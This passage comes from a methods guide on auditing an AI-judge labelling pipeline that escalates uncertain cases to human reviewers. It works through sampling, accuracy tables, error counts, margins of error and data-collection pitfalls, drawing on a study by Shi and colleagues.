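3. Ask an expert panel to label both samples blind and in mixed order.
4. Ask ordinary reviewers to answer the kept cases too, without the verdict, and run a second AI judge on both samples.
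5. Score every source against the panel's labels, then combine the two samples using the weights $q$ and $1 - q$.

Suppose a judge escalates 15% of cases, and the team audits 400 kept cases and 400 escalated ones.

| Who decides | Kept cases | Escalated cases | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides everything | 94% | 62% | 89.2% |
| Reviewers decide everything | 82% | 70% | 80.2% |
| A second judge decides everything | 92% | 66% | 88.1% |
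| The judge, with the second judge on escalated cases | 94% | 66% | 89.8% |
| The judge, with reviewers on escalated cases | 94% | 70% | 90.4% |

Escalation beats the AI judge alone by 1.2 points and reviewers alone by much more. But a second AI judge would have provided half of the gain at a fraction of the cost. Reviewers scored four points higher than the second judge on the escalated cases, but 400 cases are too few to establish a difference that small. The team therefore doesn't yet know whether it needs human reviewers.

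A second judge may do less well in practice because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's errors correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.60) than people's errors did with either model's (about 0.41). People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. The team should choose a second judge from a different developer and measure both its accuracy and how many of the first judge's mistakes it corrects.

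If reviewers normally see the judge's evidence, the reviewers-only row doesn't reflect purely human judgment on escalated cases. The cases that the team has reviewers label without seeing the judge's output give a fairer figure.

### Counting each type of error

The same audit shows where the remaining mistakes come from.

| Outcome | In the samples | Per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, verdict wrong | 24 of 400 | 510 |
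| Escalated, judge and reviewers both wrong | 68 of 400 | 255 |
| Escalated, reviewers overruled a correct verdict | 52 of 400 | 195 |
| Escalated, reviewers corrected a wrong verdict | 84 of 400 | 315 (not errors) |

More than half of the 960 wrong labels come from cases that no reviewer saw. Better reviewers can't fix these, so the team should work on the judge or its confidence score first. If most of the errors were harmful overrides, the team should look for kinds of cases where reviewers do worse than the judge and stop escalating them. Where the judge and reviewers are both often wrong, specialists are more likely to help.

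The gain depends only on the corrections and the harmful overrides. With $b$ corrections and $c$ harmful overrides among $n$ escalated cases, the 95% margin of error for the reviewers' lead is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the lead is 8 points, give or take about 5.7. Multiplying by the escalation rate gives a gain of 1.2 points in the final labels, with a range of about 0.35 to 2.05. A sample of 400 escalated cases has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

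Auditing more kept cases wouldn't narrow that range, because the final label on every kept case is the judge's verdict. If a task has only two possible answers, the panel can also skip the escalated cases where the judge and the reviewers agreed. That leaves 136 cases to label instead of 400, but the team can no longer tell how often the judge and the reviewers were both wrong.

Mistakes among the kept cases are harder to find because only 6% of those verdicts are wrong, but the second judge can help. Suppose the task has two possible answers and the two judges disagree on 10% of the kept cases. With the accuracies in the example, those 850 disagreements per 10,000 cases include 340 of the first judge's mistakes, a rate of 40%. The other 7,650 kept cases include 170 mistakes, or about 2%. The panel can check a larger share of the disagreements as long as the team weights the results accordingly.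 It still needs to check a random sample of the rest, because both judges were wrong on those 170 cases.

Wrong passes and wrong failures again need separate counts, because in Shi and colleagues' results, using people's answers would sometimes have reduced one and increased the other. On household-robot tasks with clearly specified actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted. Using people's answers on these tasks would therefore have led to 46 fewer unsafe tasks being accepted and 14 more safe tasks being refused.

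On reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive that people judged correctly, and people wrongly called two deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. Letting people decide these cases would raise overall accuracy but let more deception through, which could be a bad trade if the judge's purpose is to catch deception. A deferral message can also make reviewers miss more faults, so an audit should use the display they normally see.

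### Mistakes in the audit itself

Data collection problems unrelated to reviewers' judgment can skew a comparison. Shi and colleagues found and corrected two such problems. On one dataset, leftover data from earlier rounds had given the group without AI help more than seven answers per question, while the groups with help had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so AI help looked harmful when it wasn't. On another dataset, their software discarded answers in an unexpected format, which removed 25.8% of the answers from people without help but almost none from one of the groups with help, whose form allowed fewer formats.

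Escalation could easily make a comparison of human results unfair, because escalated cases often receive more reviewers than ordinary ones and "can't tell" answers may be dropped from only one of the samples. The team should use the same number of reviewers per case for every human result in its table, and report how many answers it excluded from each sample and why.

Mistakes that the panel shares with the reviewers also make the gain look larger than it is, because when a reviewer replaces a correct AI label with a wrong one, the change can be counted as a correction. The subset of reference labels that the second panel checks should therefore include some cases counted as corrections.

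The team needs to repeat the audit when it changes the judge, the threshold or the display, and every few months even if it changes nothing. Small regular samples are usually easier to manage than one large annual audit, and the team can combine them if the process hasn't changed.

If an audit shows that escalation helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the team should keep escalating the first group, let the judge decide the second, and measure the effect of this change on new cases in the next audit. New cases are needed because, with eight tasks and 50 escalated cases from each, escalation will appear to help or hurt on several tasks by chance. Choosing among tasks based on those results creates the same bias as choosing a threshold on the evaluation data.
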